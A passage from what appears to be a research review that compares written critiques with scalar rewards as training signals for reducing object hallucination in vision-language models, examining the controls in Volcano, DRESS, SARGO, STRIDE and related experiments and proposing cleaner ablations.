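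The gap also depends as much on LLaVA-RLHF as on critiques. LLaVA-RLHF's reward had no measurable effect on the hallucination rate, so Volcano⁻ was compared with a model that hallucinated about as often as the base. Other training on scalar signals, such as RLAIF-V's preference labels, has worked much better, so a model trained on a stronger scalar signal could have outperformed Volcano⁻.

Among other differences between the two models, Volcano⁻ learned to write the dataset's reference answer after each critique, while LLaVA-RLHF's policy learned from scores on its own answers. The reference answers come from instruction data that the base model may already have seen, so they may not have taught it much. Fine-tuning the base model on the same answers without the critiques would have shown how much the answers contributed, but the paper has no such control.

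Volcano⁻ could also revise each answer up to three times during the test, while LLaVA-RLHF answered once. In the main 7B model, the revision loop accounted for about half the improvement over the base model. If the same was true of Volcano⁻, its first answers would contain 60 or 61 hallucinations, compared with LLaVA-RLHF's 65.

The source and amount of feedback differed too. GPT-3.5 wrote critiques for the first question in each of about 127,000 examples, while LLaVA-RLHF's reward model learned from 10,000 human comparisons. The grading may also have differed. The figures for LLaVA-RLHF and its base are identical to those in the LLaVA-RLHF paper, so Lee and colleagues may have copied them instead of grading the answers again, and GPT-4, the grader, may have changed between the two papers.

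The comparison uses only MMHal-Bench. POPE, which has far more questions, would have given a much more precise answer. The result could mean that critiques work better than scalar rewards, but the extra rounds of revision or a weak reward could have produced much the same result.

### DRESS with and without its critiques

DRESS offers a cleaner test because its training data contains both signals, a rating and a short critique of each answer. Chen and colleagues also trained a version with the ratings but not the critiques. The two versions had the same base model, critic and kind of loss, and neither revised its answers during the test.

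The table shows scores out of 100 from GPT-4, which graded the answers with detailed captions of each image as a reference.

| Feedback used in training | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.17 | 56.33 | 81.66 | 70.05 |
| Ratings, no critiques | 76.93 | 59.50 | 79.12 | 71.59 |
| Ratings and critiques, no suggestions | 77.14 | 60.18 | 83.10 | 73.47 |
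| Ratings, critiques and suggestions | 77.67 | 61.33 | 84.27 | 74.42 |

All the feedback together raised the average by 4.37 points, to 74.42. Without the critiques, the gain was only 1.54 points, to 71.59. On this measure, adding the critiques helped more than the rating did alone.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The three scores in the row without critiques average 71.85, not the published 71.59, which would reduce the gap from 2.83 points to 2.57. The full model's description score is 61.33 in this comparison but 62.17 in the paper's main results. Either the paper contains small errors or GPT-4's grades varied by almost a point, and the paper reports no error bars.

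It is also unclear exactly what the researchers removed. They describe the reduced model as trained "using only the numerical score feedback", so it may have lost GPT-4's suggestions for improvement as well as the critiques. Removing the suggestions alone led to a drop of 0.95 points. If the reduced model lacked both, the critiques may account for a little under two points of its drop.

The bigger problem is that the test doesn't measure hallucination separately. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to give low scores to answers with hallucinated or irrelevant content, but the scores also depend on usefulness and reasoning. Two-thirds of the total drop came from the reasoning questions, where the version without critiques scored below the model with no feedback training. On detailed descriptions, the task closest to captioning, the drop was only 1.83 points.

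Chen and colleagues did not measure CHAIR for the reduced model. They limited the ablation to one test because of the cost of GPT-4, but CHAIR uses object labels and does not need GPT-4. They also did not test a version with critiques but no ratings. The experiment therefore suggests that adding critiques to ratings is useful, but it does not show that critiques could replace ratings or that critiques reduce hallucination.

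### Text about the image and a scalar reward

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, measured hallucination directly and controlled the training more closely. They trained three models on the same 10,000 COCO images for one epoch, using each of four methods:

- In self-distillation, the teacher reads object labels, labels for background regions and human captions.
- GRPO uses a scalar reward, which a program calculates from the objects named in each caption.
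- The combined method adds the distillation loss to the GRPO loss.
- SARGO uses the same reward as GRPO, but the text about the image determines how much of the advantage each token receives.

The table shows the share of captions with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench.

| Training | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 54.7% | 54.3% |
| Self-distillation | 55.7% | 56.7% | 51.3% |
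| GRPO | 45.3% | 44.7% | 47.0% |
| Both losses added | 54.3% | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| SARGO | 34.7% | 35.3% | 30.7% |

Self-distillation had little effect, while the scalar reward lowered the rate by 7 to 10 points. The rates are consistent with a test set of 300 images. At that size, the unpaired 95% interval for the gap between the two methods on Qwen3-VL-4B would be roughly 2 to 18 points. The gap on Gemma3-4B is 4.3 points, which could be due to chance.

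AMBER, which has over three times as many images, ranks the two methods in the same order for all three models. After self-distillation, 60.3%, 62.5% and 52.3% of the models' captions contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4%, 43.3% and 46.7% after GRPO. These figures account for chance in the choice of images but not for variation between training runs, because the paper reports only one result per model and method.

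The two signals were based on much the same information about the images. GRPO's reward uses COCO's object labels and any objects named in the human captions, and the teacher receives those same labels and captions. The teacher's text also includes details that the reward does not use, such as colours and positions, but distillation still reduced hallucination less than GRPO did.

GRPO had an advantage on CHAIR because its reward penalizes the two things CHAIR measures, the share of hallucinated objects in a caption and the presence of any hallucinated object. But its lead was not limited to the metric it trained on. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check every sentence against detailed annotations from another dataset, which showed hallucinations in 33.2% of the sentences from Qwen3-VL-4B after self-distillation and 25.2% after GRPO. GRPO also led by about four points on each of the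 other two models.

After GRPO, fewer of Qwen3-VL-4B's captions contained a hallucination, but the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated stayed at 10.3%. Coverage on AMBER fell, as the next table shows.

| Coverage on AMBER | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 74.2% | 74.7% | 68.7% |
| Self-distillation | 74.4% | 75.1% | 68.5% |
| GRPO | 71.5% | 74.2% | 69.5% |
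| Both losses added | 73.5% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| SARGO | 76.2% | 76.3% | 70.2% |

Adding the two losses removed most of GRPO's improvement. On all three models, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose above its level before training. Li and colleagues argue that the distillation loss follows the teacher's preferences regardless of the reward, so it can reinforce a token that GRPO penalizes. Weighting the two losses differently might have worked better.

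SARGO had much lower hallucination rates and higher coverage than GRPO, with the same reward and images. The text was therefore very useful for distributing the reward, although training the model to imitate it had little effect.

If the text makes a word more likely, SARGO gives that word more credit when the caption's advantage is positive and a smaller penalty when it is negative. For example, a penalty for an invented spoon would fall mainly on "spoon" and much less on "silver pot".

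SARGO reduced hallucination more when it applied its weights to both positive and negative advantages than when it applied them to only one. On AMBER, 5.2% of the objects Qwen3-VL-4B mentioned were hallucinated with the weights only on positive advantages, compared with 3.9% for the full method and 7.2% for GRPO. On Object HalBench, the share was 6.9% with the weights only on negative advantages, compared with 5.8% for the full method. SARGO applies the weights only when a caption's hallucination score and overall reward are both above average or both below. Without this condition, the AMBER share rose from 3.9% to 5.1%.

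Changing the reward itself had even larger effects than changing how training distributed it. SARGO's reward combines a hallucination score with terms for coverage, length and repetition. Li and colleagues removed parts of this reward in turn and retrained Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Reward used with SARGO | Captions with a hallucinated object, Object HalBench | Coverage, AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 34.7% | 76.2% |
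| Without length and repetition terms | 11.0% | 58.0% |
| Without coverage term | 30.7% | 62.3% |
| Without hallucination term | 51.0% | 77.2% |

Without the length and repetition terms, the model wrote extremely short answers. Its hallucination rate fell by 24 points, more than twice the difference between GRPO and SARGO, but its answers left out much of the image. Changing the scalar reward can therefore affect the results more than adding text guidance does. An experiment that tests only one scalar reward may measure the effects of that reward more than those of scalar feedback in general.

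The teacher's text only describes the image, so the results show only that a scalar reward can beat distillation from descriptive text. A critique of each response might have been a better training signal.

### Choosing by score and revising by critique

The fourth comparison involves no training. In *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, Zhao and colleagues compared their revision method with several others on two frozen models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some of these methods sample three answers and keep the one with the highest score. Another follows Volcano's critique-and-revision procedure for three rounds.

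The table compares the Volcano-style method with selection by VisualPRM, a reward model for visual reasoning. The CHAIR figures are for 1,000 COCO images, and the last column is accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions.

| Method | Qwen, CHAIR per response | Qwen, CHAIR per object | LLaVA, CHAIR per response | LLaVA, CHAIR per object | LLaVA, AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 7.0% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 70.3% |
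| Best of three by VisualPRM | 6.0% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 2.1% | 74.3% |
| Volcano-style critique | 7.0% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 69.3% |

Neither method is consistently better. Compared with critiques, selection by score gives a response-level hallucination rate one point lower on Qwen and one point higher on LLaVA, but these differences mean little when the reported standard deviations are 0.6 to 0.8 points. The five-point gap in AMBER accuracy is clearer and favours the score. With critiques, the model was slightly less accurate than when it gave a single answer. The two methods tied on a test of hallucination in video, although a different model scored the candidates there.

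The choice of score mattered more than the choice between scoring and critique. When CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, selected Qwen's captions, 8.0% contained a hallucinated object. With CycleReward, which also measures this match, 13.0% did, nearly twice the rate for a single answer. Critique did far better than CycleReward but only about as well as VisualPRM, so testing just one of these scores would have led to a different conclusion depending on which was chosen.

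The Volcano-style method also differs from Volcano in two ways. Zhao and colleagues used Volcano's prompts on models that had never trained on critiques. They also always kept the revision, whereas Volcano has a final step that chooses whether to keep it. Volcano's own revisions did not help without that step. The experiment therefore gives a selection step only to the scoring methods.

VisualPRM is also a separate model trained to evaluate answers, while the critiques come from the same frozen model that made the mistakes. However, the critique method uses more computation. It calls the model seven times per answer and takes 230 seconds per caption, compared with 38.5 seconds for a single answer. Best-of-three needs only three captions and their scores.

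Stronger models may make better use of critiques. The Volcano-style method lowered the response-level CHAIR of GPT-5.5 from 12.0% to 9.0% and that of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 3.0% to 2.5%, but left Claude Haiku 4.5 at 8.0%. Zhao and colleagues did not report best-of-three results for these models, so these critique-based results cannot be compared with score-based ones.

### Closer controls in neighbouring experiments

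Some recent experiments hold more of the training fixed, but they leave out either the critiques or the images. *DreamRealm* (2026) starts from the same Qwen3.5-9B weights and uses the same data to train versions with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO and its own method, RealmMatch, then tests each for hallucination. It has no version trained on written critiques, and adding one would make the experiment a direct test of the Volcano claim.

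Among text-only studies, *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) adds critiques to GRPO while keeping the reward. When the model gets a reasoning problem wrong, a critic compares its answer with a verified solution, quotes the incorrect sentence and explains the error. A teacher with this critique in its input then guides the update, mostly on the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens after it.

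Adding the critiques raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problems by 5.5 points over GRPO alone. However, giving the teacher the verified solution with no critique raised it by 5.8 points. Much of the benefit could come from information in the solution that GRPO's reward doesn't convey.

Another result is stronger evidence that the critiques themselves help. When the teacher already had the solution, adding critiques improved accuracy from 56.7% to 60.6%. GPT-5-mini wrote those critiques, so some of the gain could have come from a stronger model's knowledge. But when the model being trained wrote its own critiques with access to the solution, accuracy still rose to 59.3%, about two-thirds of the gain with GPT-5-mini.

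This result contrasts with the SARGO experiments, where adding a text-based loss to GRPO made hallucination worse. The critique term applies only to wrong answers and mainly near the error, while SARGO's distillation baseline applies to whole responses. The tasks also differ, so the contrast doesn't show that critiques would have kept the combined method from worsening hallucination on images.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B as text-only customer-support agents. One version learned to imitate answers that GPT-5.5 had drafted, checked for unsupported claims and revised. Another learned through GRPO, with a reward based on how many claims in its answers the evidence supported and how many verified claims from human replies its answers covered. A judge found hallucinations in 13.6% of the first version's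 text answers and 8.6% of the second's.

The scalar reward's apparent win doesn't isolate its effect from that of critique, because both versions criticize their own answers in writing as they draft, check and revise them. The versions differ in whether the model learns by imitation or from a reward, and also in their training data. The second version gave a text answer in 88.9% of conversations, compared with 60.2% for the first. Per 500 conversations, that works out at about 38 hallucinated answers against 41, so the GRPO version gave many more answers with a similar number of errors.

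As with SARGO, reward design mattered a great deal. The model hallucinated in 76.7% of text answers when trained with an early reward for only coverage of verified claims, and in 24.8% when trained with a reward for only factual precision. Stoianov and colleagues reached 8.6% after combining the two rewards and adding penalties for specific errors that human reviewers had found.

### What each experiment controlled

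The SARGO paper appears twice in this table because it contains two useful comparisons.

| Experiment | Comparison | Held fixed | Not held fixed, or not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Critiques against a scalar reward | Base model, test questions | Source and amount of feedback, reference answers as targets, training method, revision during the test |
| Chen and colleagues | Ratings with and without critiques | Base model, critic, type of loss, one answer per question | Possibly the suggestions for improvement; hallucination not measured separately |
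| Li and colleagues | Distillation from text against GRPO | Base model, images, length of training, most of the annotations | Type of loss, similarity of the reward to the test; the text is not a critique |
| Li and colleagues | GRPO against SARGO | All of the above, plus the reward | Only the token weights and the rule for applying them; the text is not a critique |
| Zhao and colleagues | Selection by score against revision by critique | Frozen model, test images | Source of the judgement, amount of computation, a final choice between answers; no training |
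| *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* | GRPO with and without critiques | Base model, reward | Access to the verified solution, use of a stronger critic in some versions; no images |
| Stoianov and colleagues | Imitation of self-checked answers against a claim-level reward | Base model, test conversations, self-checking format | Training data, targets, share of conversations answered; no images |

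## Explanations for the differences

Volcano⁻ differed from LLaVA-RLHF in more than the form of its feedback. Its critiques carried more information than a score and could point to the error. Its revision loop let it process the image again and use more computation, and GPT-3.5 had access to the correct answers when it wrote the training critiques. If Volcano⁻ does hallucinate less, any of these differences could be the reason. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing one factor at a time, because each explanation predicts a different result.

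### How much a judgement can convey

Information theory measures a message by the possibilities it rules out. Picking one of $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits. A preference label picks the better of two captions, so it carries at most one bit. If a caption makes twelve claims and exactly one is false, naming the false one takes

$$\log_2 12 \approx 3.6 \text{ bits}$$

If the false claim is the pot's colour and eight other colours are equally plausible, naming the correct colour takes another $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, for a total of 6.6.

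A pass/fail reward often carries less than one bit of information, because a predictable result conveys little. When 1% of attempts succeed, the reward carries an average of 0.08 bits. Song and colleagues derive a related limit. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeed, reliably estimating even one component of the gradient can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts, or about 100 when 1% succeed.

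Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), who present a method for training text models to reason in *STRIDE*, argue that scores also hide the differences between errors. In their example, one solution to $2x + 5 = 13$ continues with $2x = 13 + 5$, and another jumps straight to $x = 3$. Both steps get a score of 0.2, although they need different corrections. Similarly, a caption with a red pot and one with an invented spoon can both earn a reward of 0.

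The paper overstates how much of the loss comes from reducing a whole chain of reasoning to one dimension. A single rating from 0 to 10 could carry up to 3.5 bits, almost enough to identify one of twelve claims, but judges use it to rate overall quality instead.

Scoring repeated samples also recovers some of the information that a single score loses. Suppose each of the twelve claims appears in a random half of the policy's captions, and a caption scores 0 whenever it contains the false one. A true claim has a $1/2^n$ chance of appearing in exactly the same captions as the false one across $n$ captions. After seven captions, the expected number of true claims that the scores can't distinguish from the false one is 11/128, or 0.09, so seven scores usually identify the error. Scoring every claim separately would identify it in one caption. Real captions from one model tend to repeat the same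 mistakes, though, so the policy would need more of them. Scores also can't reveal that the pot is silver unless some caption describes it that way.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that fewer bits can be an advantage. With $k$ attempts per problem and a pass/fail reward, reinforcement learning gets at most $k$ useful bits. But features that affect the reward keep correlating with it across samples, while everything else averages out. A written solution contains many more bits, but nothing marks which ones matter. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics while adjusting only 13 parameters (208 bits). Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while imitating written solutions raised it to 83%.

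A model can improve a lot from very little information, at least when it already has most of the skill. This may apply to many hallucinations. If a model can already recognize that a pot is silver, training only has to make that answer more likely. However, the experiment did not include critiques, which do identify the details that matter.

A direct test would use one critic and one training method, and vary only how much of each judgement the model receives. One copy of the model would be told only that a caption contains an error, a second would also be told which claim is false, and a third would be given the correct value too. If the gains grew with each addition, the result would fit the information explanation and the location explanation equally well. A fourth copy could therefore receive a message that carries as much information as the second copy's but doesn't locate the error,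 such as which of twelve types the error belongs to. If the amount of information is what matters, the fourth copy should do as well as the second.

Tayal and colleagues suggest that rate-distortion theory, the study of how far a message can be compressed before it loses information the receiver needs, might eventually predict such results.

### Knowing where the error is

If a critique helps mainly by locating the error, scores attached to individual claims should work just as well. Claim-level and clause-level rewards have beaten response-level ones in several image experiments, but none of them included a model trained on critiques of the same claims.

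STRIDE comes closer, although it works on mathematics. It trains a generator to solve problems and a verifier to comment on each step and judge whether it is correct. When every attempt at a problem fails, the generator restarts partway through with the verifier's comments in its prompt, and is rewarded only if the new final answer is right. An earlier method, TANGO, turns its verifier's judgements into a score for each step. The two verifiers were about equally accurate throughout training, yet STRIDE reached 84.6% on the MATH-500 benchmark and TANGO 81.4%.

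This gap can't be attributed to the comments alone, because only STRIDE restarts from partial solutions. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that restart without the comments.

| Where the generator restarts | Verifier's comments in the prompt | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No restarts (GRPO) | No | 74.6% |
| At the first error | No | 74.8% |
| At the first error | Yes | 78.5% |
| At every step up to the first error | No | 79.1% |
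| At every step up to the first error | Yes | 84.6% |

Restarting at the error without comments did almost nothing, while adding comments gained 3.7 points with one restart and 5.5 with several. On 500 problems, the smaller gain could be chance, but the larger is less likely to be. Knowing the error's location was therefore not enough here, although the version without comments made limited use of it, mainly to set where the generator resumed.

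With images, a message that gives only the location can help a great deal. In *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. In 42% of cases, the reasoning contained two incompatible statements about the same thing in the image, such as that a sign points left and then that it points right. The researchers took one correct and one wrong statement from a model's own reasoning and added both to the end of it. The model's accuracy was then 82.8% when the correct statement came last and 20.9% when the wrong one did.

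The researchers then added a sentence that named the object and attribute in dispute without saying which statement was right. Accuracy rose to 66.6% when the wrong statement came last and barely changed, at 81.8%, when the correct one did, so the models weren't simply reversing their answers. But the right value was already in the text, so the models only had to choose between two candidates, whereas a model that has written only "a red pot" would have to come up with "silver" itself.

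An experiment could test whether the location of the false words is all that matters in a critique. It could borrow the design of VISD, in which a reward determines whether a response becomes more or less likely and a teacher model determines how much each word's probability changes. One version would set these amounts from a critic's marks on the false words, and the other from a teacher that is given the same critic's full explanation. If only location matters, both versions should reduce hallucination equally.

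### A second look at the image

Lee and colleagues instead propose that writing a critique makes the model use more of the image. Their evidence comes from attention weights, which set how much the model uses each image patch and each earlier token when it generates the next token.

The Volcano paper compares the 7B model's attention to the image while writing its first answer with its attention while writing its critique, using MMHal-Bench. Each image patch has a separate weight for every layer, attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) and token. To get one number per patch, the researchers averaged the three highest weights across layers, then the three highest across heads, and then the $l$ highest across tokens, where $l$ is the length of the shorter text. On average, the model attended to the image more strongly and over a wider area while writing the critique.

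In the berry example, the model attended mostly to the rim of the pot while it wrote "red". During the critique, it attended to the whole image, and its attention for the words "silver" and "red" was strongest on the matching areas.

The analysis covers only questions where Volcano chose the revision as its final answer. Attention may have risen just as much when a critique was useless or wrong, and if so, the rise would not explain the successes. Lee and colleagues also tried several ways of combining the attention weights and kept the one that gave the clearest picture.

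The method can also favour the longer text. Suppose that in both texts one token in four gives a patch a weight of 0.03 and the others give it 0.01. A four-token answer averages 0.015. A sixteen-token critique has four high weights, and since only its top four tokens count, it averages 0.03. The critique appears to attend to the patch twice as strongly, although the pattern is the same. Volcano's critiques may still attend more to the image, but the published maps can't separate that from the effect of length.

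Even an accurate measure of attention would be weak evidence about cause. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) found that four models attended to the relevant part of an image about equally strongly whether their answers were right or wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the right regions of flags, car logos and three-legged animals but often still gave the wrong answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports the same mismatch between attention and answers.

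*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) points out that raw attention weights from individual layers don't reliably show which tokens influenced the output, because each layer mixes information between tokens. When the researchers traced influence through the whole network for a plain black image, fewer than 10% of the image tokens accounted for more than half of that influence.

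Changing the attention and observing the result is a better test. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) increased the attention weights on the image, and hallucination scores fell. This supports the idea that more attention to the image can help. But a model that critiques its own answer also has that answer in its input, which changes the problem.

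Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, placed one false statement about the image at the start of a model's reasoning. They tested ten models on questions about everyday photographs that each model could answer unaided. The models kept 94% of their correct answers when a neutral sentence was put in the same place, but recovered the right answer only 50% of the time after the false statement. Models that accepted the false statement still attended to the object in question. Steering their attention towards the image didn't help, and prompting them to check led them to reject true statements as well, but fine-tuning on examples of successful recovery worked.

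Hübotter and colleagues found a similar effect in code. When they included the model's failed program in the teacher's prompt, the share of new attempts that produced the same output as the failed one rose from 10% to 30%, and the trained student's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

Looking at the image again does not reliably improve accuracy, even without a planted error. Ma and colleagues grouped answers by how many times the model returned to the image and found that statements from the last look were no more accurate than those from the first. From one look to the next, 4.2% of statements changed from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. A second look also cannot correct some errors. *InCue* (2026), a method that strengthens attention to relevant regions, still failed when the target was so small that the image tokens had lost the detail, or when the model defaulted to red as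 the color of a fire hydrant.

Lyu and colleagues' other main result suggests how a critique could help anyway. When they replaced the photograph with a written description that contained the same fact, recovery rose from 50% to 86%. Models are apparently much better at checking a claim against text than against an image. "The pot is silver" may therefore work because it turns a visual fact into words that the model can use, whether or not the model re-examines the image. The same reliance on text would also make a model more likely to accept a false critique. In these tests, however, the description replaced the image, while a critique appears alongside it.

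Researchers could separate the two effects by fixing the text of the critiques and changing what the model has when it revises.

| Available during revision | If a second look is what helps | If the words are what help |
|---|---|---|
| Image and critique | Large gain | Large gain |
| Image and the instruction "check the image again" | Large gain | Little gain |
| Blank image and critique | Little gain | Large gain |

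This covers only the revision. Writing the critique might also require looking at the image again, so another version could use equally accurate critiques from a model that is given annotations but not the image.

### More computation

Volcano takes about twice as long per answer as LLaVA-1.5, so a fair comparison would give the baseline time for about two ordinary answers. Volcano's ablations lack a control that fits this budget, in which the model samples a second answer and chooses between the two. If this control hallucinated as rarely as Volcano does, the critiques would add nothing beyond the extra attempt.

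Another control would keep the loop but give the model a critique written for a different image. The number of calls and the amount of text would stay about the same, and only the relevance of the feedback would change.

Ma and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their method, PINC, which uses two small text models to find contradictions in the main model's reasoning. PINC then names the disputed object and attribute and lets the main model continue. They compared it with a generic hint, which needs no detector, and with a majority vote over three samples. The table gives the change in accuracy averaged across four models and four benchmarks, calculated from the published figures.

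| Method | Questions with contradictory statements | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Generic hint | +3.1 points | −1.7 points |
| Majority vote over three samples | +2.5 points | +0.9 points |
| PINC | +8.4 points | +1.2 points |

PINC also beat the majority vote on overall accuracy in all 16 comparisons. A specific message therefore improved accuracy more than extra reasoning or samples did. The tests measure accuracy on questions about spatial relations, counts and attributes, so they don't show the effect on free captions.

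STRIDE also took longer to train, at 40 hours on eight graphics processors compared with 32 for GRPO. When Zhang and colleagues gave GRPO the full 40 hours, it scored 74.4% on MATH-500 with more training steps and 75.2% with larger batches, while STRIDE scored 84.6%. GRPO reached only 79.6% even when it could sample 16 answers and keep the one a reward model rated highest.

SDPO, which trains on error messages, matched GRPO's final accuracy on code with a quarter as many generated answers. On very hard coding problems, it was as likely as independent sampling to find a solution, with a third as many attempts. Computation alone doesn't explain these results, but they all come from tasks with checkable answers. On images, DRESS is slight evidence against the computation explanation, since it gave only one answer per question in the tests and still scored higher with critiques than without them.

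### Better training data

Volcano trained on reference answers and on critiques written using those answers, while LLaVA-RLHF's policy received only scores. Volcano may have done better because it trained on more correct text about images.

Learning that one pot is silver does not help a model describe the next photograph. The model could reuse a learned link between the look of polished metal and the word "silver", or a general habit of describing things the way the reference answers do. Correct text is not always enough, though, since RLAIF-V reported worse results with human-written responses.

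Some of the gains in text experiments could also come from the knowledge of a stronger or better-informed critic. Song and colleagues used a much larger critic, and *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* used verified solutions.

STRIDE is harder to explain this way. Its verifier is about the same size as the generator and is rewarded only for correctly judging whether the whole solution is right. GRPO uses the same final answers, so the critiques bring in no outside facts. By GPT-5's grading, the verifier's accuracy at locating errors rose from 8% to 68% during training, and the share of its critiques that were helpful rose from 12% to 75%. When Zhang and colleagues used the untrained verifier throughout, the generator scored 75.2%, barely above GRPO. The generator therefore needed good critiques, but not from a better-informed source.

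Researchers could test the data explanation on images by fine-tuning a model on the reference answers, then training three copies of it. One copy would train on critiques written from the annotations, another on scores computed from the same annotations, and the third on critiques the model itself writes after seeing the image but not the annotations. If the data explains Volcano's advantage, most of the gain should appear after the initial fine-tuning, and the model's own critiques should add little.

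Another useful test would be to remove every mention of one kind of fact, such as colour, from the reference answers and critiques. If the trained model still stopped calling silver pots red, it could not have learned the colours from the annotations, so it must have learned something more general about checking its claims against the image.
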